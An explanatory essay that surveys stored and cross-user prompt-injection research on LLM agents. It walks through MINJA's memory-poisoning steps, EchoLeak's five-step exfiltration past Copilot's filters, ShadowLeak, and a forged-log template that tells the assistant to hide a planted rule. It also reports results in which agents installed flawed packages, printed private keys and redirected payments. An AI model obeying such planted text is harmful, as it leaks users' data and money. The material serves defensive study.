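A store that the assistant has to search gives less protection than the 50% suggests if the attacker chooses his subject well. Half of all items may not be retrieved, but the ones that are retrieved are likely to be relevant to the task. The false bank details in the notes assistant are useful to the attacker only when the user asks about paying that supplier, and that request would lead the assistant to search for the supplier's name.

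An agent can also move an item from one kind of store to the other. Gadgil and colleagues planted an instruction to install an outdated software package in a preferences file, which the agent read only if it followed a reference to it. GPT-5.2 never installed the package, but it took the instruction to be legitimate, told the user to install the package, and copied the instruction into AGENTS.md, the file that Codex loads at the start of every session. Later sessions would therefore load the instruction without having to follow a reference.

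### What the text does when it returns

After injected text is read back into the context, it must still change what the model does for the attack to succeed. In tests by Xie and colleagues, attacks meant to plant a false fact succeeded from start to finish in 73.6% of attempts, compared with 35.5% for attacks meant to change an action and 6.8% for attacks meant to change a preference.

The paper attributes this order to how much the stored text has to override. A model can accept a false account number as one more piece of information. To redirect an action, the text has to change how the agent uses its tools. To change a preference, it has to displace criteria the agent already applies, such as a user's request for the cheapest flight. In 52.7% of the failures at this stage, the agent had kept to its existing criteria, which supports the explanation.

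False facts also don't fit well with the idea of prompt injection as hidden commands. The command acts in the first session, when it gets the assistant to save something, and leaves only a statement that may look like any other note. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which a document, web page or code repository causes the assistant to save an invented memory about the user. The memory can go unused at first and then reappear in several later conversations.

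Gadgil and colleagues found a less orderly pattern. They built a workspace for a fictional software engineer and planted one hostile instruction at a time in the file where it would look most natural. They then gave the agent an ordinary task, such as adding a search algorithm to a small program. The table gives the share of ten trials in which the agent followed the planted instruction.

| Model | Adds code that prints the user's private key | Installs a package with known security flaws | Recommends one brand of credit card |
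|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

The planted text for the private key called the code "license-audit telemetry", but the two stronger models never included it. Both usually installed the outdated package, which looked like normal project setup. In the one trial where Opus 4.7 declined, it pointed out the package's known flaws and chose a safe alternative. Models seem to resist a stored instruction when its content is plainly harmful, but this does little to protect against instructions that could easily have come from the user.

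Ten trials give only rough percentages. The same test of Haiku 4.5 with the private key produced 80% in one series and 60% in another, and a model with a true rate of 25% would show no successes in ten trials about 6% of the time. The columns are also not directly comparable, because each instruction was in a different file. GPT-5.2 scored 0% for the package because it failed to run the command, not because it resisted the attack. The code for the private key only printed the key, so the test shows that an agent would write dangerous code but doesn't show that a thief would receive the key.

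In *MemHarmBench*, once agents had stored a rule from outside content, they followed it in 59 to 76% of later sessions. Multiplying these rates by the share that stored the rule gives an overall rate of 49 to 63%, somewhat above the 41.9% average reported by Xie and colleagues. The agent program made more difference than the model. OpenClaw followed the rules more often than Claude Code, by 12.5 percentage points when both used GPT-5 and by 17 points when both used Gemini-2.5-Flash. Changing the model within one program changed the rate by at most about three points. The programs also kept different kinds of state between sessions, so memory alone may not account for the gap.

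Wang and colleagues also checked whether the user could have noticed the attack. In 55.7% of the sessions that started with a stored rule, the agent followed the rule and completed the user's task without odd behaviour such as looping or contradicting itself. For example, the expense summary has every field filled in but goes to the wrong recipient. An attack that makes the agent abandon the task is easier to spot and also seems to work less often. In one set of tests, the user asked for three products to be ranked by score. When the planted rule was to put the lowest-scoring product first, and that product fitted the request, OpenClaw followed the rule in 45% of cases and Claude Code in 35%. When the rule was to write an unrelated summary instead of the ranking, they followed it in only 5.0% and 2.5%.

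These are decisions in written documents, and nobody paid Harbor Clearing. The results also call for some caution because GPT-5 judged them and was one of the two models tested.

The ranking test also contradicts Xie and colleagues' finding on preferences, that stored text rarely changed a choice (6.8% on average). In *MemHarmBench*, 35% and 45% of the rankings put the wrong product first even though the model could see the scores. In *Bad Memory*, Opus 4.7 never recommended the planted credit card, but GPT-5.5 recommended it every time, despite a rule elsewhere in the workspace to stay neutral between brands.

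Differences between models explain part of this. In Xie and colleagues' tests, 41.2% of the preference attacks in finance succeeded against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, while none succeeded against GPT-5-mini in any domain. The framing may explain more. Wang and colleagues presented the preference as a working convention that the agent had agreed to adopt, so following it could look like obeying the user. No experiment has yet varied the framing while keeping the models and tasks the same. Until one does, the 6.8% figure is a poor reason to dismiss the buttons that Microsoft found, especially since many of their prompts assert that a company is a trusted source, which is closer to a false fact than to a preference.

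### More chances, and no need for the attacker to be there

An injection within one session only has to get the model to obey it once. A stored injection also has to be saved and later retrieved, so it has more ways to fail in any single later session. But if one session doesn't retrieve it, it stays in the store, and a later session still might.

Suppose that the write rate is w, that each later session loads the item with probability r, and that a loaded item takes effect with probability a. If the sessions were independent, the chance of at least one success in n sessions would be

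P(n) = w × (1 − (1 − r × a)ⁿ)

If the agent has to search the store, and w = 0.77, r = 0.5 and a = 0.65 (close to the averages that Xie and colleagues measured), the chance that the attack has succeeded is 25% after one session, 53% after three and 75% after ten. It can never exceed 77%, because later sessions can't retrieve an item that the agent did not save.

Outcomes across real sessions are correlated, which favours the defender. Wang and colleagues exposed Claude Code to a hostile rule in 120 cases, then gave it the same ranking task immediately, after two unrelated sessions and after four. With GPT-5, the agent followed the rule in 42 cases at first and in 36 after four sessions. It stopped following the rule in nine cases and started in three, so the outcome was the same both times in the other 108. With Gemini-2.5-Flash, the outcome also changed in only twelve cases. A model that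 ignores a stored rule once will mostly ignore it again if the task is the same. Stored rules also disappeared slowly, since GPT-5 still had 52 of its original 60 after four sessions of other work.

Later sessions help the attacker most when something has changed, such as the user's data. The attacker in SearchLeak could take only what Copilot could find at the time of the click, whereas SpAIware collected messages that the user wrote after opening the page.

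A different model may also read the stored text later. In *Bad Memory*, Opus 4.7 always refused to print the private key, but the hostile instruction was still in its file after every three-session sequence. Opus 4.7 identified the credit-card rule as a probable injection, ignored it and asked the user whether to delete it. The rule survived in nine sequences out of ten. Asking first is sensible, because an agent that deletes the user's files on suspicion could do damage. But it leaves the text for the next model that reads the file, and Gadgil and colleagues point out that a user nearing a usage limit may switch to a weaker model. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, however, removed the private-key instruction in most sequences and replaced it with a rule against code that prints private keys.

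Work done in one session can also make an injection more likely to succeed in a later one. Haiku 4.5 added the code that prints the private key in 60% of first attempts. This rose to 100% in second attempts, when the user asked for another algorithm in the same project. Gadgil and colleagues attribute the rise to the first session's work, because the new program file already contained the code and made it look like the project's normal style. The injection was then in both the instruction and the program file, so a user who deleted the instruction would still have the code. Haiku 4.5 installed the flawed package less often in second attempts (10%, down from 80%), but only because the package was already there.

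One hostile instruction can make a later one less likely to succeed. Opus 4.7 installed the flawed package in 70% of trials when that attack came first in a sequence, and GPT-5.5 did so in 50%. When the attack on the private key came before it, neither model installed the package. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that this obvious attack made the models treat the other text more cautiously.

The attacker does not have to be present when the agent reads the stored text again. He can take down the web page after the agent has visited it once, and he doesn't need to guess the later request or send anything when it comes. *MemHarmBench* removed the hostile note before the second session, as a careful attacker might. A user who then finds the wrong recipient in an expense summary has no document to trace it to, only a line in the agent's memory that looks like one of his own rules. The attacker can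 also stay involved. Rehberger showed that a planted memory could make ChatGPT repeatedly fetch new instructions from a server, which turns a single injection into remote control.

The time between the two sessions also makes detection harder. Xie and colleagues tested four guardrails, small models that classify text as safe or suspicious. The guardrails detected between 0 and 14.8% of the attacks when the text first arrived, and between 0.4 and 36.2% when it returned from the store, counting only items that the agent had saved and loaded. PIGuard had the best result both times. The paper does not report how often the guardrails raised false alarms. All four were free, openly available models, so commercial filters might do better. But even a better classifier would have difficulty detecting a planted fact, because by June the supplier's false account number is one line in a page of notes,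 and nothing in that line distinguishes it from a correct one.

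## How does one user's text come to steer another user's assistant?

The supplier's false account number could mislead only the person whose assistant had saved it. If 40 people's assistants read the same notes, the number can also mislead someone who never opened the supplier's page. Cross-user poisoning is when one user's input causes an assistant to act wrongly while serving another user.

One user's text can steer another user's assistant if the assistant searches a single memory bank shared by all users whenever anyone asks a question, or if it takes part in a group conversation and reads the whole history before answering any member. In Xie and colleagues' formula for the context, a shared memory bank lets other users write part of p, the material fetched from stores. A group conversation lets them write part of H, the history of the current session, so an attack there may not need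 long-term storage.

### A memory bank that everyone's questions search

Some assistants save each question together with the steps they took to answer it. When a new question arrives, the software finds the most similar saved questions and adds them, with their steps, to the context as worked examples, which the model tends to imitate. Pooling these examples across users is useful because once a hospital's assistant has worked out how to look up a patient's last prescription, it can reuse the method for every doctor.

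MINJA, an attack that Dong, Xu and colleagues presented in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) at the NeurIPS conference, exploits this design. The attacker has an ordinary account. He can ask questions and read the answers, but he cannot edit the memory bank or change what other people ask. Suppose he wants anyone who asks about patient A to receive the data of patient B. The attack then runs as follows:

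1. The attacker asks a normal question about patient A and adds a false claim that A's data are now stored under B's number.
2. The assistant accepts the claim, repeats it as the first step of its own reasoning and looks up patient B. The system saves the question and the reasoning.
3. The attacker asks again and leaves out part of the claim. The assistant finds its earlier answer among the worked examples and makes the same switch.
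4. He continues until his question contains no false claim at all, and the assistant still looks up patient B.
5. A doctor asks about patient A. The software retrieves the attacker's records because they resemble the doctor's question, and the assistant imitates them.

Steps 3 and 4 gradually shorten the question because the software compares questions, and one with an odd claim attached is less likely to match an honest one. By the end, the saved question looks innocent and the error remains only in the assistant's reasoning.

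Dong and colleagues tested this on a health-record assistant with two hospital databases (MIMIC-III and eICU), a shopping assistant, and an assistant that answered multiple-choice questions. For each row of the table, they chose nine pairs of a victim and a replacement. They usually asked 15 attack questions per pair, mixed at random with 50 honest questions about other subjects, and then tested 30 new questions about the victim. The multiple-choice tests were smaller.

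| Assistant | Model | What the attacker changed | Malicious records created | Later questions misdirected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health records, MIMIC-III | GPT-4 | The patient | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| Health records, eICU | GPT-4 | The medication | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| Shopping | GPT-4 | The product | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| Shopping | GPT-4o | The product | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Multiple choice | GPT-4 | The answer | 100.0% | 68.9% |
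| Multiple choice | GPT-4o | The answer | 100.0% | 68.9% |
| Average | | | 98.2% | 76.8% |

Average performance on questions about other patients and products changed by less than two percentage points, although it fell by ten in the multiple-choice tests. A doctor who checked the assistant on a few familiar patients would probably find nothing wrong.

The attack depends on users sharing a memory bank, which Dong and colleagues list as their only assumption about the system. If each user had a separate memory, the attacker's questions would enter only his own, and only he would get answers about the wrong patient. They reply that an attacker could still take over another user's account. That is much harder than asking questions, and it would let him misuse the account directly.

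They also describe pooling as common in existing agent frameworks, because assistants need many examples from varied work. One of their illustrations, ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting, is weak because it lets OpenAI use conversations for training, which is different from letting one user's chat search another user's memories.

### How far honest records weaken the attack

In MINJA's main tests, the honest questions never concerned the victim, so memory held almost no records about patient A except the attacker's. Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* that the high success rates came from idealised conditions like this. A hospital's assistant would already have many correct answers in memory, which it could retrieve instead of the attacker's records.

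The test of this argument used a health-record assistant with one memory shared by staff. It covered one pair of patients, one question (how long the patient's last intensive care stay was) and 50 wordings of the false claim. The table shows the proportion of attacks that made the assistant give the wrong patient's answer.

| Honest records already stored | Most records retrieved per question | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
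|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 62% | 52.94% |
| Six | 3 | 6.67% | 0% |
| Six | 5 | 20% | 13.33% |
| Six | 10 | 38% | 27.27% |

Only two of the six honest records concerned the victim, and the other four were general health questions. Yet when the assistant retrieved three records, the six honest records cut GPT-4o-mini's rate by about nine-tenths. The two relevant records matched the new question better than the attacker's did, because they named only patient A, as the question did, while the attacker's also named patient B. When the assistant retrieved more records, it included lower-ranked matches, and the attacker's were again among them. The tests with five and ten records also used four attack questions instead of two, but this change made no significant difference on its own.

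Dong and colleagues had found a similar effect in one of their tests. When they raised the number of honest questions from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate on MIMIC-III fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. It fell only from 95.6% to 88.9% on eICU, and from 98.9% to 97.8% in the shopping test. They suggest that questions in MIMIC-III are short and similarly worded for every patient, which makes the attacker's records harder to pick out. Both papers report that honest records can weaken the attack, but only the later one presents this as the normal case.

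The later study also tested a weaker attack than MINJA, which removes the false claim completely before the victim asks anything. In Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues' example, the second and final attack question omits only a last sentence and still states that patient A's data are now under patient B. Their software also measured similarity by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. A leftover claim adds many characters, so it greatly lowers the measured similarity. Dong and colleagues compared texts by meaning, using numerical representations called embeddings, and their attack worked about equally well with all six embedding models they tried.

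The later study's results are also rough. They come from one pair of patients, and 6.67% of 50 is not a whole number, so the calculation must have left out some runs or used a different total. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) cautions that success rates for memory attacks are not directly comparable between papers, because papers use different procedures and count different things. The fall from 62% to 6.67% within one study is therefore more informative than the gap between 6.67% and MINJA's 76.8%.

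Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues go on to argue that attacks would be very unlikely to succeed in real health systems because these contain millions of records, but this does not follow from their experiment. Most of the protection came from two relevant records, so it depends on how many correct answers about the same patient are in memory rather than on the memory's total size. Even a large memory will have none about a patient admitted this morning, because nobody will have asked about that patient yet. In tests reported in *MemPoison* (2026), with 8,000 honest records in memory, the paper's own attack usually got a single malicious record retrieved first. MINJA needed more malicious records to do as well, but the tests never used more than four. Pooled memory is probably safest on subjects that many people have already asked about and least safe on new ones.

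Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues also tried to keep the attacker's records out of the memory by having a model score how trustworthy each new record was. GPT-4o-mini rejected all 23 records it scored, including the honest ones, so the memory stayed empty. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 82 of 151 and gave all 82 the highest possible score, although 54 of them came from the attacker. The false claim that a patient's data has moved to a new number is plausible, because hospitals do sometimes make such changes. A model can find out that the claim is false only by checking the database.

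All these tests used models that are now old. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested the much newer GPT-5.6-Luna with five memory systems and found that stored injections could influence later sessions in all five. Its tests followed one memory through a series of tasks, and the hostile text arrived in a tool's output, so they do not show how well MINJA would work today.

### One assistant with a common conversation history

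A group chat gives an attacker a more direct route, because the assistant reads his messages without having to search for them. Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *MURMUR*, introduced the term "cross-user poisoning" for attacks on assistants of this kind. Their attacker is a member of the group who can send a limited number of messages and cannot edit the history. He chooses a sequence of actions, S, such as sending an email to a certain address. The attack succeeds if, at some later step t, the assistant is serving an innocent user and

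S ⪯ Π(Wₜ)

Here Wₜ is the record of the assistant's tool calls and their results at that step, Π keeps only the actions, and ⪯ means the attacker's sequence matches them. The definition requires the assistant to take an action, so merely repeating the attacker's opinion to someone else would not meet it.

Defences against indirect injection rely on treating a web page or a CV as data, so that the assistant does not follow instructions in it. This fails in a group chat, where every member is entitled to instruct the assistant. "Copy Dana on all travel bookings" could be a sensible team rule or an attempt to collect colleagues' itineraries, and either way it is a user's instruction. A filter that blocked every instruction would make the assistant useless. The assistant would have to know whose bookings each member may make rules about, and that information is not in the text.

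Current models are also poorly equipped to keep users apart. As Yang, Zhu and colleagues explain in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026), most training data have a single user role. When several people talk to one assistant, the software usually merges their messages into that role and writes each speaker's name into the text. The model receives the names as ordinary text, so an attacker can type another user's name. In the same paper's tests of 26 models, leading models frequently failed to keep to a stable order of priority when users' instructions conflicted. *Harness-MU* (2026), a later design for assistants with several users, sets an explicit order of authority, and its tests include users who claim privileges they do not have.

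Patlan and colleagues tried the attack on two real products, using their own accounts and chat server. One was Continua, an assistant for group chats. Its safeguards against one user affecting another stopped working when the attacker made Continua write in an unusual spelling. The attacker then gave it a rule about reminders, and when another user asked for a reminder, Continua put the attacker's link in it.

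The other was ElizaOS, a framework for building agents that can handle cryptocurrency. ElizaOS blocked many simple injections and kept a record of them in its history, which made it more likely to refuse the next one. But it did not check who had written the entries in that history, so the attacker used Discord, a chat service, to plant fake entries that looked like genuine messages. The agent used the same memory on every platform, so it later redirected a payment that someone requested on X. Patlan and colleagues write that it sent "actual cryptocurrency", but the transaction they cite took place on Sepolia, a test network whose coins have no market value. The test therefore shows that the agent would redirect a payment, but not that anyone lost money.

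### How often the attack succeeded, and how long it lasted

To measure how often attacks succeed, Patlan and colleagues converted existing single-user tests into group conversations. Simulated users booked flights, handled office email and files, or worked in Slack, a workplace chat program. The assistant read every message, but each user saw only those about their own task, so the victims never saw the attacker's message.

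The first two columns of figures below are averages over the three settings, from sessions with one attack and one innocent task each. The last two come from 103 longer sessions per model, each with one attack and five innocent tasks. The filter is an openly available detector from the security firm ProtectAI.

| Model | Attack success rate | With the filter | Longer sessions with at least one task affected | Share of those with four or five tasks affected |
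|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.9% | 56.3% | 103 | 84% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.4% | 43.3% | 72 | 61% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 51.0% | 30.7% | 69 | 29% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 18.8% | 6.8% | 35 | 23% |

Patlan and colleagues report that most successful attacks affected at least four of the five tasks. This is true of the total only because of the two more capable models. A stronger model is better at retaining a standing instruction and applying it to every task, whether a team leader or an attacker wrote it. The weakest model also failed most of its ordinary flight tasks, so its low rate is not evidence of caution.

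Patlan and colleagues contrast these rates with those for indirect injection. GPT-4.1 obeyed hostile text in 0% of the office tests and 1.9% of the Slack tests when it arrived in a tool's output, but in 45% and 82% when text with similar aims arrived as a user's message. Claude Sonnet 4's rates were 0% and 1.0% for tool output, and 77% and 98% for user messages. They conclude that models have learned to treat tools as untrusted but cannot tell one user's authority from another's.

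The experiment does not isolate that cause, because the wording changed along with the route. The injections in tool output used standard wording from a 2024 public test, and developers have had time to train models against it. The template used in group chats imitates a stretch of the system's own log, with an order from an administrator, the assistant's agreement and a notice that the rule is now in memory. It also tells the assistant not to mention the rule unless somebody asks. The paper calls the attacker's messages "ordinary-looking", but this template does not resemble an ordinary request. Ye and colleagues found that models judge where text comes from largely by how it sounds, so the forged log may have worked because it sounded like the operator. A test with the same wording in both places, or with a plain request from a colleague, would show how much the confusion between users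 contributes.

Patlan and colleagues tested a defence that sorts users into groups by task. A small model classifies each new user's first message as either joining an existing task or starting a new one. The assistant receives only the messages and tool results from that user's group. The attack success rate fell to zero in all three settings.

| Setting | Tasks completed without grouping | Tasks completed with grouping |
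|---|---|---|
| Slack | 81.3% | 66.7% |
| Office email and files | 72.0% | 75.1% |
| Flights | 46.7% | 44.1% |

The drop in Slack comes from sorting errors, which can hide messages that a user needs. The zero is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the attacker in these tests was not working on any of the victims' tasks, so correct sorting was bound to keep his message away from them. Patlan and colleagues acknowledge that grouping does nothing against an attacker inside the group, and they leave attacks on a chosen group to future work. The sorting depends on what a newcomer writes, so an attacker who wants to interfere with a trip to Lisbon could start by saying he is helping to plan it.

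### The same failure without an attacker

A colleague's text can mislead an assistant even when the colleague means no harm. Suppose a doctor asks a shared health-record assistant for the five most frequent lab tests and adds that, for his dashboard, microbiology cultures count as lab tests. The answer is correct for him. A second doctor then asks the same question without mentioning cultures and receives a list that includes them.

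*No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this unintentional cross-user contamination, which it defines as harm that occurs when an assistant reuses something valid for one user while serving another, for whom it is wrong. The paper distinguishes three types by what the assistant carries over: the meaning of a term (semantic contamination), a way of processing or presenting results (transformation contamination), or a way of working (procedural contamination).

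They wrote 34 harmless conventions of this sort and paired each with up to three later tasks that the assistant, running on GPT-4o, completed correctly without the convention. For the hospital databases they used the same kind of assistant and pooled memory as MINJA, and for Slack they used MURMUR's group conversations. The table shows how often the convention caused the assistant to get the later task wrong.

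| Type | Example | MIMIC-III | eICU | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | "Last year" means the past 12 months, not the calendar year | 59.3% | 88.9% | 83.3% |
| Transformation | The number of hospital visits becomes "zero" or "nonzero" | 68.9% | 66.7% | 20.0% |
| Procedural | Repeated procedures on one patient count once | 44.4% | 63.6% | 66.7% |
| All types | | 59.6% | 70.7% | 57.4% |

Yang, Li and colleagues describe the problem as prevalent, but their experiment cannot measure how often it happens in practice. The memory bank held only five records, the assistant retrieved four of them for each question, and the researchers deliberately made the earlier and later questions similar. The rates better estimate the chance that a misplaced convention causes an error once the assistant has read it. In a larger memory, correct answers to similar questions would presumably compete with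 the misplaced convention, as they did in the January study of MINJA.

Even so, the accidental error rates are of the same order as those for deliberate attacks. MINJA misdirected 57.0% of questions on MIMIC-III and 90.0% on eICU, though with a different model and procedure. An assistant that treats every saved answer as a good example for everyone will sometimes mislead people even without an attacker, but an attacker can choose the patient and the error. Many of the accidental errors were also hard to notice. On eICU, almost all were confident wrong answers, while on MIMIC-III 41% of failures produced no answer, which at least warns the user.

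Yang, Li and colleagues also tested cleaning each interaction before the system saved it. A second model rewrote the text to keep the core question and facts and remove personal preferences and local rules. If it could not separate the two safely, the system saved nothing. On Slack, where the shared material was conversation, contamination fell from 57% to 6%. It fell from 71% to 33% on eICU, and only from 60% to 41% on MIMIC-III.

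Program code caused the difference. The health-record assistant answers questions by writing code that searches the database, and it saves the code with the question. In one case, a user asked how much a patient's breathing rate had changed and wanted only the size of the change. The assistant wrote code that subtracted the lowest reading from the highest, instead of comparing the first with the last. The cleaning removed the user's request for only the size but left the code. When a later user asked the question without that request, the assistant reused the code and answered 26, which was the range of all the readings.

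Conventions that affect one line of code, such as rounding, were sometimes harmless after cleaning because the assistant wrote fresh code. On eICU, cleaning reduced contamination from these transformation conventions from 67% to 7%. On MIMIC-III it fell only from 69% to 47%, probably because that database is more complicated and the assistant copied old code more often. Procedural conventions shape the whole program, and cleaning reduced their contamination only from 44% to 41% on MIMIC-III and from 64% to 50% on eICU.

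Nobody in this study tested the cleaning against an attacker, but MINJA's finished records have the same form as the ones that got through: an innocent question followed by faulty working. A cleaner that rewrites only the text would probably find little to remove. A filter that looks for malice would have trouble catching the doctor's dashboard rule, which contains none.

### A private instruction file that becomes shared

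Text can also pass between users who have separate assistants and no shared memory bank. For example, a coding agent's instruction file can start as a private file on one developer's laptop. Software teams keep their projects in a repository, which records every change to the files and gives each member a copy. When the developer commits the instruction file, he adds his version to that record, and his colleagues receive it the next time they update their copies.

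Suppose a developer asks his agent to read an online guide and write down the setup steps for a project. The guide contains a hostile instruction to install an outdated package with known security flaws, and the agent copies that instruction into AGENTS.md, Codex's instruction file. So far, only the developer is at risk. He then commits the file to the team's shared repository. A colleague who manages the company's servers updates his copy of the project and asks his own agent to set it up. That agent reads the instruction as one of the team's rules and installs the package on a machine that holds passwords the first developer never had.

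This example is hypothetical, but in tests by Gadgil and colleagues, GPT-5.2 copied a planted instruction into AGENTS.md. They did not test what happens when a second person's agent reads the file.

The features that weakened the other attacks would give little protection here. Legitimate records can push a malicious one out of the search results, but the agent loads an instruction file without searching. Grouping users by task would put both developers together, because they work on the same project.

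A repository has advantages over a pooled memory bank. Many teams require a second person to review each change, and the history shows who committed every line. But here the history would show the developer, not the author of the guide, and a reviewer might well trust the line because a colleague appears to have written it. Removing the line also takes effort, because colleagues keep the old version until they update their copies, and separate copies of the project may keep it longer.

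Lin and colleagues list spread from an individual's memory to an organisation's as one way contamination travels. They describe a system called MAPLE-Guard that checks an entry when an agent first saves it and again when it moves from private to shared memory. A commit is a natural point for such a check, but a developer who commits thirty changed files at once may not notice the one line his agent added.

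## How does text from an outsider draw out data that other people hold?

The hostile line in AGENTS.md became more dangerous when it reached a colleague whose machine held passwords that the first developer never had. Data theft often depends on the same difference in access, where many people can write to a store but the assistant that reads it can open far more than they can. The writer doesn't have to be a colleague or even have an account with the organisation.

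### Stores that strangers can write to

Outsiders can send messages to a mailbox but can't read its contents. Support desks, sales forms and public issue trackers (lists of bug reports and requests for a software project) work similarly.

| Store | Who can write to it | Whose assistant reads it | What else that assistant may be able to open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Anyone who knows the address | The owner's | The owner's files and chats |
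| Support tickets | Any customer | A support worker's | Other customers' records |
| Sales form on a website | Any visitor | A salesperson's | The company's list of contacts |
| Public issue tracker | Anyone with a free account | A developer's | Private code |

File permissions offer little protection here. They determine who may open a file, and an employee's assistant normally opens only what the employee may open. The permission check doesn't distinguish between a file opened at the employee's request and one opened because of a stranger's message.

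### EchoLeak, from the email to the attacker's server

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found a way to take data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an employee one email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes the attack. Copilot could search the employee's mailbox, stored files and Teams chats, as well as the organisation's internal SharePoint sites. Only employees could use Copilot, so the attacker could not ask it anything. The attack took five steps:

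1. The attacker sent the email. Microsoft had a classifier that looked for injected instructions, but it missed these because they seemed to address the human recipient and never mentioned AI.
2. The email stayed in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot about some ordinary subject. Copilot searched for relevant text and added part of the email to its context.
3. The model followed the instructions. It picked out the most sensitive information in its context and wrote it into a web address on the attacker's server.
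4. Copilot's answer included an image with that address. Microsoft's software removed links and images that pointed outside the organisation, but it did not recognise a less common way of writing them.
5. The employee's browser tried to load the image. It could contact only approved sites, so the image's address pointed to a Microsoft Teams service that fetches content from other addresses. Teams requested the attacker's address, and the stolen data appeared in the attacker's logs.

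Aim's researchers first found a route through SharePoint, but it worked only if the employee accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. They then found a route through Teams that did not require this. SearchLeak used Bing for the same purpose a year later.

Step 2 was the least certain because the attacker did not know what the employee would ask. Search systems of this kind often divide a long document into passages and retrieve those closest in meaning to the question. The researchers therefore wrote one long email that repeated the instructions under headings on different office subjects, such as staff onboarding and leave of absence. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but gives no success rate.

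EchoLeak is usually called a "zero-click" attack because the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. He did have to use Copilot, though, and ask a question that brought the email into the context. EchoLeak is therefore also a stored injection. The mail system saved the attacker's text like any other message, so the attack did not require a model to write anything to memory.

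The attacker could take whatever was in Copilot's context, which might include the conversation so far and any documents Copilot had fetched, but not the organisation's whole archive at once. An employee who asked about parental leave would probably have exposed less than one who had spent the morning asking about an acquisition.

Ravia calls the underlying fault an "LLM scope violation", a form of the confused deputy problem in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's consent. Preventing this is difficult because legitimate requests can also combine outside text with internal data, as when an employee asks Copilot to answer a supplier's email from the company's price list. The difference is who asked for the combination, which a model cannot reliably determine if it cannot reliably tell instructions from data.

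Prompt injection had already taken data from production AI systems before EchoLeak. SpAIware took conversations from ChatGPT's Mac app, and Rehberger describes an earlier attack on Copilot itself, reported to Microsoft in February 2024. In that attack, a phishing email made Copilot search the inbox and hide what it found in a link as invisible characters, but the employee still had to click the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July, and EchoLeak then achieved the theft without the click. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, therefore overstate the case when they call it the first known prompt injection to cause concrete data theft in a production AI system and describe earlier attacks as largely theoretical.

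Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025 and published a notice on 11 June. According to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, Microsoft rated the flaw "Critical", at 9.3 out of 10, and told customers they didn't need to do anything. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5. Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers. Ravia adds that the researchers knew of no administrator setting that could have prevented the attack.

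### Agents that can look further

An agent that can run its own searches gives the attacker a wider choice of data to steal. In an attack called ShadowLeak, researchers targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that browses the web to compile reports, when it was connected to a Gmail account. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes an email with visually hidden instructions to find sensitive data in the inbox and then visit a web address containing that data. The instructions could name what to look for, so the attacker did not have to rely on the user's question to bring the data into the agent's context.

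ShadowLeak was also harder to notice. The agent ran on OpenAI's servers and made the web request from there, so a company that monitored its employees' browsers and computers might have seen nothing. The researchers reported the problem in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. Like EchoLeak, ShadowLeak was a demonstration, and there was no evidence of attacks on real users.

Coding agents combine public submissions with private access in the same way. One example is the GitHub connector that met all three of Willison's conditions for data theft. A developer using it might ask his agent to deal with the open issues in a public project. In one of them, a stranger has written instructions for the agent to search the developer's private projects and include what it finds in a proposed change to the public one. GitHub allows every step because the agent uses the developer's own access.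 The stranger can then read the private material on a public page.

In this case, the attacker collects the data from the same project where he planted the instructions. An agent with no other internet access, and whose interface displayed no images, could still leak data this way if it could publish to the project. But if the connector could access only the public project, the same issue could not expose private code.

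Suppose a shop's support agent reads customers' tickets, can look up any customer's record, and writes the replies. A ticket contains hidden instructions to find another customer's address and include it in the reply. If the agent follows them, it sends the address to whoever wrote the ticket, because that is where replies normally go. The shop could block this route only by no longer replying to customers.

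The damage depends on whose access rights the database applies. If it applies the agent's rights, and the agent can read every customer's record, the attacker can obtain anyone's record. If it applies the rights of the customer who wrote the ticket, the hidden text can obtain only that customer's data. This restriction would also prevent some legitimate work, such as checking whether two customers have received each other's parcels.

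### Disclosure without any injected instruction

Some systems give one user's data to another in response to an honest question. Lin and colleagues describe experiments with simulated users in *MemLeak* (Mudgal, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). *MemLeak* traced this kind of disclosure, which nobody had told the model to make, to a pooled memory whose search returned other users' entries.

Lin and colleagues give a condition that a memory must meet to prevent this:

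R(q, π, M) ⊆ {m ∈ M : π ∈ scope(m)}

Here M is the memory, q is the query and π is the person for whom the assistant is asking. R is the set of entries that the search returns, and scope(m) is the set of people allowed to see entry m. The person π must be allowed to see every entry in R. This condition does not depend on the content of the entries, so a search can violate it even when all the stored text is harmless.

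*MemLeak* tested three ownership checks, which act at different points:

- Partitioning gives each user a separate part of the store, so a search never covers anyone else's entries.
- Filtering by ownership keeps one store but limits the search to entries labelled as belonging to the person asking.
- Checking the results lets the search cover everything, then removes other people's entries before the model reads them.

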